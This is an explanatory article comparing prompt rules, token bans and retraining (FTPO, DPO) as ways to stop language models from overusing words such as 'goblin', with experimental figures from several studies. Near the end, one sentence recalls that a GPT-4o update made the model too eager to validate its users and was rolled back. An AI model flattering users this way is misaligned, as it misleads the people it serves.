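Codex's instructions include a rule that forbids GPT-5.5 to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons "or other animals or creatures" unless this is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted the rule on April 28, 2026, and Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that it appears twice in the instructions.

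A list of banned tokens could cover the six creatures named in the prompt rule, but not the rest of the rule. The phrase "other animals or creatures" includes imps, badgers and the Spanish *duende* without anyone having to think of them in advance. The rule's exception lets the model discuss pigeons with someone writing software for pigeon racing. It also allows legitimate uses of "frog", which were most of the model's uses of the word. A token ban applies the same bias whatever the user has asked about.

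The same instructions forbid platitudes of the form "I will do X, not Y". Two short examples are enough to describe the construction, whereas the Antislop sampler needs regular expressions to match similar contrasts.

The rule works only in programs that include it. A Google employee posted chat logs in which a GPT-5.5 agent wrote "goblin" to its user several times in one day, according to Gizmodo. The agent ran in OpenClaw, a separate program where the Codex rule presumably didn't apply. An OpenAI employee who works on Codex replied that this was "one of the reasons" for the rule.

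Users can also remove the rule in the prompt. OpenAI published a command that copies the instructions for GPT-5.5, deletes every line containing "goblins" and starts Codex with what remains. The command works because Codex keeps the instructions as text on the user's computer. If OpenAI had banned the tokens on its servers, users could have lifted the ban only if OpenAI offered a setting for it.

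### Word rules in Claude's instructions

Some of the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude apps contain word rules. In *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic tells Claude to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", on the grounds that Claude is honest by default and such words "come off as disingenuous". The Codex rule includes no reason. With the reason in the prompt, a model might also avoid "frankly", which isn't on the list. The prompt uses "genuinely" in a later passage about how Claude should respond to people who have had bad experiences with mental health care.

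Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that the prompt for the previous version, Fable 5, did not include the line. However, jsynowiec, who compared Claude's prompts over time, had already noted a rule against "genuinely" and "honestly" in a prompt for Claude Sonnet, a smaller model. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, calls the new line a "hot fix" and suspects that the habit was hard to train out or that someone reported it too late. The second explanation would match what happened with GPT-5.5.

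A prompt rule can restrict a kind of word in one position and for one purpose. According to O'Reilly, the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4 had a rule against starting a response by describing a question or idea with a positive adjective, such as "good", "great" or "fascinating". A logit bias against "great" would apply throughout the answer and would miss "superb". Anthropic later dropped the rule, according to jsynowiec.

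### The em dash

For a long time, asking ChatGPT not to use em dashes did not work. In the OpenAI forum thread *ChatGPT’s failure to follow persistent instruction relating to long em dashes*, one user complained that ChatGPT still used the dash even when asked to remove it from a selected sentence.

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT now avoided em dashes if users asked for this in their custom instructions, which are standing requests saved in the app's settings. Engadget reported that ChatGPT had previously kept using them despite such instructions. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* pointed out that OpenAI had not changed how often the model used em dashes by default. An apology for "ruining the em dash", which OpenAI had ChatGPT write, contained an em dash. Some users also replied to Altman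 with examples of dashes that had appeared despite the instruction.

In a post quoted in heise's *Sam Altman*, OpenAI claimed only that ChatGPT had become better at avoiding the dash and gave no figures. Nobody seems to have published a systematic count since, so it is unclear how reliably current models follow an instruction to avoid it.

A prompt rule against common punctuation is hard to follow throughout an answer because the model could break it in any sentence. Suppose a rule lowers the chance of an em dash from 30% to 1% per sentence. It prevents 29 out of every 30 dashes, but a 50-sentence answer still has a 40% chance of containing at least one ($1 - 0.99^{50}$). If the API applies a logit bias, banning the 54 tokens described earlier would stop almost all em dashes.

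### How often models obey

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) measured how the success of a prompt rule depends on how likely the forbidden word was without the rule. The test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 2,500 prompts that each have one natural answer, such as "The capital of France is ___". Rana told the model to answer in one word without using the natural answer, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt.

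| Probability of the word without the rule | Answers that used it despite the rule |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | 5% |
| 20–40% | 14% |
| 40–60% | 21% |
| 60–80% | 22% |
| 80% or more | 44% |

One-word answers are a severe test because the model can't rephrase the sentence. The trend still matters for the comparison because bans, like prompt rules, work worst when the model gives one word nearly all the probability. The model then often uses the word despite a prompt rule, while a ban forces it to use a very unlikely replacement.

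The Taboo study, *Don't Say It!*, compared a prompt rule with bans. The rule listed the forbidden words for each of 194 cards and also prohibited words with the same root. With no rule or ban, 34.0% of Gemma's descriptions complied with the game's rules, compared with 24.7% of those gpt-oss wrote without reasoning. The table gives the rates for each method.

| Model | Prompt rule | Token ban | Backtracking ban |
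|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 91.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | 97.4% | 92.3% | 87.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | 72.2% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

With reasoning, gpt-oss complied more often under the prompt rule than under either ban. But almost all the failures under the bans came from descriptions that used the word the other player had to guess, which was not on the ban list. The failures under the prompt rule involved forbidden words, though with reasoning the descriptions used only related forms of those words.

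Reasoning raised compliance with the rule from 72.2% to 97.4%, probably because the model could check possible wordings against the list before it answered. This is useful because developers often can't set a logit bias for the reasoning models that follow prompt rules best.

Older models were much worse at following a rule in the prompt. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) told chatbots to avoid a subject, the "pink elephant", in conversations designed to lead to it. GPT-4 mentioned the subject in 33% of its replies without the instruction and 13% with it. OpenHermes-13B, an open model, mentioned it in 34% of replies either way, and a smaller version's rate rose from 33% to 36% with the instruction. After the researchers trained the 13B model on examples of avoiding whatever subject the prompt prohibited, its rate with the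 instruction fell to 15%.

The model's ability to follow a prohibition thus depends partly on training, and results from 2024 are a poor guide to current models. The newer tests have a similar limit, because Rana and the Taboo study used small open models rather than the strongest ones available in late 2026.

### Words the rule doesn't name

A prompt rule can describe an entire style, but the model may apply it mainly to the words it names. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) examined an AI companion, Lita, whose instructions prohibited poetic and lyrical expression and listed specific words. The developers had tightened these instructions twice during testing in response to the model's output. The rule was in the prompt for Lita's replies but not in the prompt for its accounts of itself, so text written with and without the rule could be compared.

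The listed words were 9 to 15 times rarer per character in the replies than in the accounts. But sensory words that the rule did not list were 2.1 to 2.2 times as common in the replies as in the human participants' messages. The rule also prohibited ellipses, yet they appeared in 13.0% of the replies in which Lita reacted to a participant.

These figures come from one open-weight model, and replies differ from self-descriptions in other ways. Still, the figures suggest that a developer who writes "no whimsical creatures, such as goblins" in a prompt should, as with a ban, count mentions of creatures the rule doesn't name as well as goblins.

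### Does naming a word keep it active?

Language models often reuse words from their context, so a prompt rule that names a word could make it more likely.

Rana found that a prompt rule against a word sometimes raises the word's probability, but this isn't the usual reason the rule fails. The rule had raised the probability in 27% of the cases where it failed and 13% of the cases where it worked. Part of this gap exists because failure means the word appeared in the answer, and a word that appears must have had a fairly high probability. In another 40% of failures, the rule lowered the probability by more than ten percentage points, but not enough to keep the word out. In the rest, the rule changed the probability little.

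Rana suggests prohibiting a category, such as cities, instead of naming "Paris", but did not test this. The Codex rule does both.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for traces of a forbidden concept in a model's internal activations. The title refers to psychology experiments in which people who try not to think of a white bear may think of it more. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", sometimes followed by "Do not mention white bear". They tested 17 concepts this way, including knives and passwords.

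For each concept $c$, they trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates from the activations whether the concept is present:

$$f_c(h) = \sigma(w_c^\top h + b_c)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer of the model. The researchers fitted the weights $w_c$ and the constant $b_c$ to examples with and without the concept, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. In layer 3, at the last token of the prompt, the average score was 0.389 when the prompt never mentioned the concept and 0.667 when it prohibited it. This difference of 0.278 was the largest at any layer for this measurement and shrank in deeper layers.

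Overall, the concept was easiest to detect when the prompt asked for it, harder when the prompt prohibited it and hardest when the prompt didn't mention it. The study therefore did not find the stronger white bear effect, in which prohibiting a concept would make it more active than asking for it.

Layer 3 is an exception, because prompts that asked for the concept scored only 0.366 there. The position of the name may explain this, since the activations at the last token may mostly reflect the words just before it. "Do not mention white bear" ends with the name, while "Include white bear in the description" does not. When the prompt prohibited "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" instead of naming the bear, the layer-3 score was still 0.604. So leaving out the name, as Rana suggests, may not keep the concept out of the activations.

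Ramnauth and Scassellati also report that no answer named the concept after a prohibition, compared with 10.0% when the prompt didn't mention the concept. But they excluded answers that broke the prohibition, and their figures cover 375 answers with the prohibition and 408 without. If all 33 missing answers named the concept, the prohibition failed about 8% of the time and made little difference.

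The remaining answers were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept (by 0.012 on a similarity scale) than answers written without a prohibition. Telling the model to avoid an unrelated subject, such as flowers, raised the similarity by 0.024, so the shift may come from having any prohibition in the prompt. The probes also don't show that the detected activations influence what the model writes.

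The study tested instructions, not token bans. A ban adds no words to the context, so it can't make a word more likely by naming it. But it doesn't change the probability the model already gave the word.

Examples of desired answers in a prompt can also add words to a model's output. The prompt for Fable 5.1 illustrates a copyright rule with a request for a birthday banner showing a blue hedgehog, and suggests offering a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison made the same request, Claude offered the axolotl in almost the same words. He wondered whether axolotls would come up slightly more often in other conversations.

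### Side effects

A model can follow a prompt rule and still keep the habit in another form, much as it uses synonyms when words are banned. Anthropic's earlier prompts discouraged bullet points, and Breunig thinks this is partly why Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 packed short, list-like points into dense paragraphs. In the prompt for Fable 5.1, Anthropic relaxed the rule and explained when formatting seems out of place.

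A rule can also make the model too cautious. In the Taboo study, people guessed the right word from 24 of 63 descriptions written under a ban (38.1%), but only 15 of 64 written under the prompt rule (23.4%). The researchers think a ban pushes the model toward less obvious but more precise paraphrases, while a rule makes it vague. With so few descriptions, the difference could be due to chance. The models also gave away the answer more often under the bans, which may have helped the guessers.

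The effect of a prompt rule can be hard to predict because it depends on how the model interprets the rule. Yu and colleagues' rule against "wait", for instance, could make the word more frequent. A ban's direct effect is easier to predict because it changes only the logits of the listed tokens.

### Cost and access

A prompt rule adds input tokens to every request. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens. The goblin rule is roughly 40 tokens long, so it would add about $0.0003 per request, or $320 per million requests. A token ban adds no input tokens and almost no computation. For most developers, the difference is too small to matter. A backtracking sampler or a second model that rewrites the answers can easily cost more than a prompt rule.

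The two methods differ more in who can use them. Anyone who can type a message to a chatbot can write a prompt rule, and it works with reasoning models and in apps that have no sampler settings. A ban requires an API that applies logit biases or a model running on one's own server. A prompt rule is also easier to move to another model because it doesn't depend on the tokenizer, although the new model may follow it more or less closely.

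### Using both

A developer with access to both methods can use the rule to make a word unlikely and the ban to block it when the model would still have used it. The rule also affects the text leading up to the word, while a ban can't change that text. In the earlier bug report, the rule could lead the model to start with "The error comes from" instead of "The culprit is a sneaky little", so the ban would have nothing to block.

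Suppose a model would use a banned word in 30% of its answers. Under the $1 - Z$ limit described earlier, a ban alone could distort its output by up to 30%. If a prompt rule first lowers the share to 3%, the ban can distort what the model writes under the rule by at most 3%. This limit doesn't include side effects the rule may have.

The two methods can conflict over exceptions. The Codex rule allows goblins in an answer about folklore, but a bias of −100 would still block the word, so the model would have to misspell or replace it. Developers set the bias separately for each request, so their software could drop the ban when the user's message contains the word. That check would miss a question about "mischievous creatures in English folklore". A moderate bias would handle that case better because it makes the word less likely without blocking it.

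A ban also means the prompt doesn't have to name the word. The prompt could prohibit whimsical comparisons in general while the ban list covers "goblin" and "gremlin". Nobody seems to have tested whether this works better than naming the words in both places.

If a model doesn't accept a logit bias, a developer can use a prompt rule and regenerate any answer that contains a forbidden word. Rana likewise recommends filtering the finished text for critical uses. If the rule fails in 3% of answers and each new attempt is equally likely to fail, about 0.09% of answers will still contain a forbidden word after two attempts. But the failures in Rana's test were concentrated in prompts where the word was very likely, so some prompts would fail repeatedly and need a rewrite instead.

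## How does a ban compare with retraining?

A token ban and a prompt rule both leave a word habit in the model's weights, while retraining changes the weights. Developers can find out what taught the model the habit and leave it out when they train the next model, as OpenAI did with the goblins. Only the company that trained the model can do this. Anyone who has the weights can instead train the finished model to stop choosing certain words, though the result is more like a ban than it appears.

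### Removing the cause

After tracing the model's goblin habit to a faulty reward, OpenAI removed that reward and filtered out training data that contained creature words. Without the reward, reinforcement learning no longer pushes the model toward goblins, but the model could still pick up the habit from example answers written by earlier models, which the filter removes. The filter alone would not stop the model from relearning the habit if a reward favored goblins again.

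OpenAI had also retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. This removed a set of instructions without changing any weights, yet it caused the only drop in goblin mentions that OpenAI reports, which was in GPT-5.4 Thinking. Based on the earlier figures, about two-thirds of the mentions should have disappeared if Nerdy's users moved to other personalities.

The changes to training came too late for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's account, which dates from April 2026, therefore has no figures for a model trained without the reward. According to Wu and colleagues, OpenAI published a note in September 2026 on how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna communicate. It covers stock terminology and awkward phrasing, but it compares selected answers side by side and doesn't measure a rate, so it doesn't show whether the goblins are gone. A direct test would be to give GPT-5.5 and a GPT-6 model the same few thousand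 prompts, without the Codex rule, and count the mentions of creatures in their answers.

Filtering can also remove useful training data. A filter that dropped every example that mentioned a creature would also drop examples about biology and folklore. OpenAI doesn't describe how its filter handled such cases. It says it aimed to make goblins less likely to appear too often or in the wrong place, which is a more modest goal than removing the word entirely.

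This kind of repair also depends on finding a cause that can be removed. OpenAI had a single reward to remove, but the suspected causes of "delve" are spread across many ratings and example answers.

A company could instead keep its rewards and add a penalty for the habit. But reinforcement learning can only penalize what appears in the answers the model generates during training. *Typhoon OCR 2* (2026) describes this problem in a model that transcribes Thai documents, which its developers were training to stop repeating itself endlessly. At a temperature of 1.0, the training samples rarely included such repetition, and the model kept repeating itself at temperature zero. The developers lowered the training temperature to 0.8 so that enough bad answers would appear.

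A rare word habit has the same problem. Suppose the training software compares 16 answers to each prompt and a model uses "goblin" in 3% of its answers. Only 39% of these groups of 16 would contain an answer with "goblin" to penalize ($1 - 0.97^{16}$). For a word that appears in 0.1% of answers, only 1.6% of groups would contain one.

### Xiaomi's three-day replacement

The Chinese company Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro with downloadable weights on September 22, 2026, according to *'Better than DeepSeek'* (Franzen, 2026). On September 25, Xiaomi replaced the model behind its API with a version that repeats itself less, but kept the same name.

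This result does not show a quick cure for a word habit, because the repetition was in the model's tool calls rather than its prose. Wu and colleagues explain that Xiaomi counted a response as repetitive if the model called the same tool twice with the same arguments. Xiaomi did not count repeated sentences, nearly identical calls, or calls repeated in a later response. The rates also varied with the software that ran the model as an agent.

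Wu and colleagues treat the replacement as a change of the underlying model, but they don't explain how Xiaomi made the new version. It could have come from a small fine-tune, more reinforcement learning or a different saved copy from the original training run. The case therefore shows only that a company can change the model it serves within three days of a release.

Developers who use such an API may see a habit change suddenly while the model's name stays the same, so Wu and colleagues recommend recording the time of every sample. The replacement also did not change copies of the original weights that people had already downloaded.

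### Training away a single token

Paech and colleagues wanted to remove overused phrases from a finished model without slowing it down, as their backtracking sampler does. Their method is called Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), and it trains the model on one token at a time. Each training example has three parts:

- a prompt and the beginning of the model's answer, such as "Once upon a time, Princess"
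- one rejected token, which would begin a banned phrase, such as "Elara"
- several chosen tokens that would also fit, such as "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde"

The backtracking sampler produces these examples as a by-product, so nobody has to write or rate answers. Each time it backtracks, the software saves the text before the banned phrase, the token that started the phrase, and the alternatives that passed the min-p filter.

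Training then minimizes a loss, a number that is high when the model does the wrong thing. FTPO's loss has three terms. The first compares the logit $y_c$ of each chosen token with the logit $y_r$ of the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_{c \in C} w_c \ln\left(1 + e^{\,m - \Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_{c \in C} w_c}, \qquad \Delta_c = y_c - y_r$$

Here $C$ is the set of chosen tokens and $m$ is a margin, set to 2 by default. The loss is large when a chosen token trails the rejected one and shrinks as it pulls ahead. The weight $w_c$ switches the term off at the right moment:

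$$w_c = \text{clamp}\left(\frac{m - \Delta_c}{m},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

"Clamp" means that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1. Once a chosen token leads by the full margin, its weight is zero, so it no longer affects training.

In the earlier bug report, "goblin" had a probability of 40% and "typo" 10%, with "gremlin" and "mistake" in between. Suppose "goblin" is the rejected token and the other three are the chosen ones. A lead of 2 logits makes a chosen token $e^2$, or 7.4, times as likely as "goblin". If only the logit for "goblin" moved, it would have to fall by 3.4 to give "typo" that lead, which would reduce the probability of "goblin" to 2.2%. FTPO's target is therefore closer to a moderate logit bias than to a ban of −100.

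The second term keeps the chosen and rejected tokens from moving too far from their logits in the original model, $y^{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{j \in T} \max\left(|y_j - y_j^{\text{ref}}| - \tau,\; 0\right)^2$$

$T$ contains the chosen tokens and the rejected one. They can move by up to $\tau$ without any penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows with the square of the distance. The third term covers $N$, the rest of the vocabulary, which gets no free movement at all:

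$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nontarget}} = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{j \in N} \left(y_j - y_j^{\text{ref}}\right)^2$$

The total loss is the first term plus the other two, each multiplied by a constant that sets its strength.

Both penalties apply to logits rather than probabilities. When "goblin" drops from 40% to 2.2%, as in the bug report, the probability of every other token rises by 63%, even if no other logit changes. A penalty on changes in probability would penalize those increases, and training would push down the logits of thousands of unrelated tokens to correct them.

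Paech and colleagues tested what happens without these safeguards on gemma-3-12b, the Google model whose overused words they had counted. With the default settings, the logit of the rejected token fell by 3.93 on average, the logits of the chosen tokens rose by 1.23, and the other logits moved by 0.26. The odds of the rejected token against a chosen one therefore fell about 170-fold. Writing quality, which another language model scored out of 100, stayed at 68.

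Raising the margin to 16, so that the first term hardly ever switched off, reduced quality to 20 and made the model repeat single words. Removing the second term reduced quality to 40. Both changes suppressed more of the banned phrases (98% and 95%, compared with 85% for the default), so a badly damaged model can look successful if suppression rate is the only measure.

### Older ways to train against words

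Unlikelihood training is an earlier method with a similar purpose. Welleck and colleagues introduced it in 2020 to stop models from falling into loops, and Li and colleagues extended it to chatbots later that year. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss for each unwanted token $r$. In its basic form, the penalty is

$$-\ln(1 - p_r)$$

which is close to zero when the token is unlikely and very large when the model is almost sure of it. A training step on this penalty lowers the unwanted token's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability. In the bug report, "gremlin" would gain the most, as it does under a token ban, because the penalty contains no information about which replacement is better. FTPO's list of chosen tokens supplies that information, and its third term keeps the other tokens where they were.

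Direct preference optimization (DPO) does use a preferred alternative. It normally compares two complete answers, but it can also compare two tokens that follow the same text. In that case the softmax denominators cancel, and the loss depends only on the gap $\Delta$ between the two logits and the same gap in the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta - \Delta^{\text{ref}})\big)$$

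The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how soon the loss levels off. At $\beta = 0.1$, which Paech and colleagues used in their main comparison, the loss levels off very late. After the gap has grown by 10 logits, a 22,000-fold change in the odds, each training step still pushes on the gap 54% as hard as at the start. FTPO would have stopped pushing long before then. At $\beta = 1$, the same growth would reduce the push almost to zero.

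The DPO loss also depends only on the preferred and rejected tokens, and it can fall even when the preferred token becomes less likely, if the rejected token's probability falls more. Paech and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO had this effect and made models' wording less varied.

### Four methods on one model

Paech and colleagues made the most direct comparison between bans and retraining. They tested a token ban, their sampler, and retraining with FTPO and DPO on gemma-3-12b. They used lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 overused patterns and had each version of the model write 1,000 stories. GPT-5 scored the writing for spelling, coherence, repetition and overall quality. The original model got 67.8 out of 100.

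The token ban did worst. With 8,000 patterns, its score fell to 28, and its stories were full of repetition, misspellings and incoherent passages. The sampler removed every listed pattern, and its stories scored slightly above the original model's. The table gives the results for the two kinds of retraining. MMLU tests knowledge in many subjects, and GSM8K is the set of word problems from the "wait" experiments. Diversity measures how varied the vocabulary is, with the original model at 100.

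| Method and list length | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Diversity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 67.8 | 100 | 59.0% | 88.8% |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 101.1 | 55.9% | 87.6% |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 97.7 | 56.5% | 88.0% |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 95.1 | 59.2% | 88.9% |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 91.0 | 54.1% | 84.7% |
| DPO, 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 81.9 | 54.9% | 86.1% |
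| DPO, 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 73.9 | 57.1% | 86.4% |

FTPO removed more patterns than DPO in every case and damaged the writing far less. The difference in quality was largest in a separate test with stories of about 30,000 tokens, which are long enough for any repetition to get worse. The original model scored 51.3. The FTPO versions scored between 47.5 and 52.3, while the DPO versions fell from 36.6 with the shortest list to 26.9 with the longest.

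The knowledge scores are harder to interpret. FTPO lowered the model's MMLU score by three points with the shortest list and not at all with the longest, and DPO also lowered it most with the shortest list and least with the longest. If removing words damaged the model's knowledge, longer lists should have done more harm. The particular training examples may explain the pattern, or it may be chance, since the table has only one trained model per row.

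Much of the damage DPO did to writing quality in the main comparison came from the settings. Training with both methods continued until the model preferred the chosen token in 85% of the examples, but in a separate test, the writing of DPO-trained models started to deteriorate at around 40%. A developer who used DPO would probably stop sooner or choose a higher $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 1 and a list of 1,000 patterns, DPO reduced writing quality by less than 1% and still removed 74.7% of the patterns. FTPO removed 94.4% with the same training data, so it remains the better method on these figures.

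The result for the token ban is even weaker evidence about ordinary bans. In the published configuration for the 2,000-pattern list, half the patterns are single words and half are phrases of two or three words. A token ban on a phrase such as "voice barely whisper" removes the word "voice", and banning the whole list this way removes a large part of the vocabulary that a story needs. An ordinary ban, such as one on "goblin" and "gremlin", should leave that vocabulary intact.

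Paech and colleagues also tried FTPO on two other models with lists of 1,000 patterns. FTPO removed 89.5% of the banned patterns from Mistral Small's writing, and the model's writing score rose slightly. Llama 3.3 70B tended to become repetitive when trained on preferences, so they trained only its output layer, which turns the model's internal activations into logits. This kept the quality almost unchanged (64.3 before, 63.2 after) but removed only 66.4% of the patterns.

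All the writing in these tests was fiction, and language models judged all of it. Paech and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the main comparison with 96 prompts from another collection, but those prompts were also for creative writing. They suggest that human raters check the scores and that other researchers test the method on different kinds of text. The results could differ for habits in bug reports or medical summaries.

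A 92% suppression rate can still leave a word heavily overused. If FTPO reduced every word by that proportion, "unsettlingly" would still be about 290 times as common as in human writing.

### A ban built into the weights

A model retrained with FTPO uses its old phrases less often even without a ban, but the trait that produces them may remain. For gemma-3-12b, Paech and colleagues trained only the last five layers and the output layer, to disturb the model as little as possible. For Llama, they trained only the output layer.

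The Llama case allows a definite answer. The output layer computes the logit of token $v$ by multiplying the model's final activations $h$ by a list of weights for that token, $w_v$. Training changes the weights by some amount $\delta_v$, so the logit becomes

$$y_v' = (w_v + \delta_v) \cdot h = y_v + \delta_v \cdot h$$

A logit bias adds a fixed number to $y_v$, while FTPO adds $\delta_v \cdot h$, in effect giving the retrained Llama model a logit bias that varies with the text so far. Training did not change the layers that compute the activations, so the activations for any given text are the same as before, and any disposition those layers contain is still there.

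A bias that varies with context improves on a fixed one, which is the same in a bug report as in an answer about folklore. When Paech and colleagues repeated their test with requested phrases, FTPO still let the model use a phrase that the prompt called for, as their sampler had.

In gemma, the five retrained layers can do more than adjust the logits, so the argument applies only to the layers before them. But each training example still begins where a banned phrase would start and teaches the model to put something else there. That is enough for Princess Elara, where a different name is all that's needed. For the goblins, the example would begin after "The bug was a little", and "gremlin" could be among the chosen tokens if it isn't on the ban list. The model would learn a different ending for the metaphor, but it wouldn't be directly trained against starting one. FTPO has this limit because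 its examples come from the sampler, which has the same limit.

Retraining could still weaken a trait indirectly if, as with a ban, preventing the first "goblin" also prevents some later mentions of creatures. Paech and colleagues measured only the listed patterns, the quality and variety of the writing, and scores on general tests. None of these would detect a whimsical manner without its usual vocabulary. Testing for one would require training a model against "goblin" and having people rate how whimsical its answers to serious questions are.

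Unlike a ban, OpenAI's repair addresses the trait itself by removing its cause. A model trained without the faulty reward should not develop the playful manner that came with it, although some of the trait could survive through subliminal learning if the training data reuses answers from the earlier model.

### Do new habits take over?

Training a model to avoid its overused words means training it toward others, which it could then overuse instead. For example, it might start giving every princess the same new name. FTPO reduces this risk by raising the probability of several alternatives at once, while DPO raises only one per example. This may partly explain why vocabulary stayed varied under FTPO but shrank by up to a quarter under DPO.

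The software that Paech and colleagues published is designed to look for new habits. It counts the overused patterns in 2,000 unrestricted texts, then generates a second set with those patterns banned and counts again. According to a comment in the configuration file, further rounds catch overused phrases that emerge after the first ones are gone. But the settings published for the 2,000-pattern list add no new patterns after the first round, so the ban list doesn't change. The second count also happens before the retraining, so it doesn't cover habits that the retraining creates.

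One result suggests that the retrained model did not simply replace its old clichés with new ones. Paech and colleagues listed the 200 most overused words and phrases of each model and of several human authors, then grouped the lists by similarity. The list for the FTPO version of gemma-3-12b was closer to the human authors' lists than that of any other model they tested. However, new and unusual habits could also explain this result, because they would make the model's list unlike those of other models. The paper doesn't include a list of the words that became more common after training, which would show directly whether the model had picked up new habits. The GPT-5 scores can't show this, because GPT-5 judged one story at a time and couldn't notice a name repeated across many stories.

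### Time, money and access

Repeating a training stage is expensive. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's technical report, puts the cost of reinforcement learning at $2.6 million for the Pro model and $0.9 million for the smaller Flash. A company that discovers a faulty reward at the end of such a stage would have to spend roughly that much again to retrain without it, and accept a delay. At the price used earlier, $2.6 million would pay for including the goblin rule in about 8 billion requests. Companies therefore have good reason to wait and fix the reward when they train their next model, since they have to run the stage anyway and the fix adds almost no cost.

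FTPO takes far less computation than Xiaomi's reinforcement learning. In the configuration Paech and colleagues published, the software generates two sets of 2,000 texts, each up to 1,000 tokens long, for a total of at most 4 million tokens. A single step of Xiaomi's training used at least 2.7 billion. By default, FTPO generates the texts on one graphics chip, compresses the model during training to save memory, and goes through the training examples at most once. A small company or a determined hobbyist could do this for a model of gemma's size. The retrained model runs as fast as the original.

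The delay in retraining comes more from investigating the cause than from computing. About five months passed between OpenAI's first count of goblins and its published account of the cause, whereas a token ban would have taken effect with the next request.

Retraining requires access to the weights. FTPO also needs a special loss and the original model's logits, so only the companies that own closed models such as GPT-6 or Claude could apply it to them. With open-weight models, developers have to repeat the work for each one. They could reuse some of the ban list, since "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 66 of the 67 models Paech and colleagues examined. The training examples can't be reused, because they consist of one model's tokens and the alternatives that had a high probability under that model.

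### Undoing the change

A developer can lift a token ban by deleting a line from the request, and can apply it to one customer's answers but not another's. Retraining changes the model for everyone who uses it, unless the developer keeps the new weights separate. Developers can do this with FTPO because Paech and colleagues implemented it with LoRA, which lets them run the same model with or without the added weights.

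When retraining goes wrong, a company can return to an earlier version of the model. Wu and colleagues recall that OpenAI did this in 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made the model too eager to validate its users. Standard tests and user preferences had not revealed the problem before release. A mistake in a ban list is easier to find, since the list is short enough to read and each entry has a predictable direct effect.

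Retraining can have side effects far from the words it was meant to remove. *Typhoon OCR 2* reports that when reinforcement learning could change all the weights of the language model, the model quickly drifted from its starting point and training became unstable. The paper also describes an earlier attempt to use a repetition penalty at decoding time, which reduced loops of repeated text but could also discourage correct repetition, such as the same digit in several table cells. That side effect was easy to foresee from how the penalty works, while the drift became apparent only during training.

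Choosing the wrong words is also a more serious mistake in retraining, because the change is permanent. Paech and colleagues warn that their method could suppress legitimate dialects or the styles of minorities, and they recommend that a person review every list before use. A ban on the same words would do the same harm, but only until someone corrected the list.

A change made by training can also wear off, as the learned watermark described earlier did. FTPO's adjustment might fade in the same way if a developer later fine-tunes the model on text full of the old phrases. A ban in the server's settings would still apply after any amount of retraining, as long as the tokenizer stays the same.

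Developers who run their own models can combine retraining with a ban. After FTPO has removed 92% of the banned patterns, the backtracking sampler would only have to correct the rest, so it would slow the model down much less.
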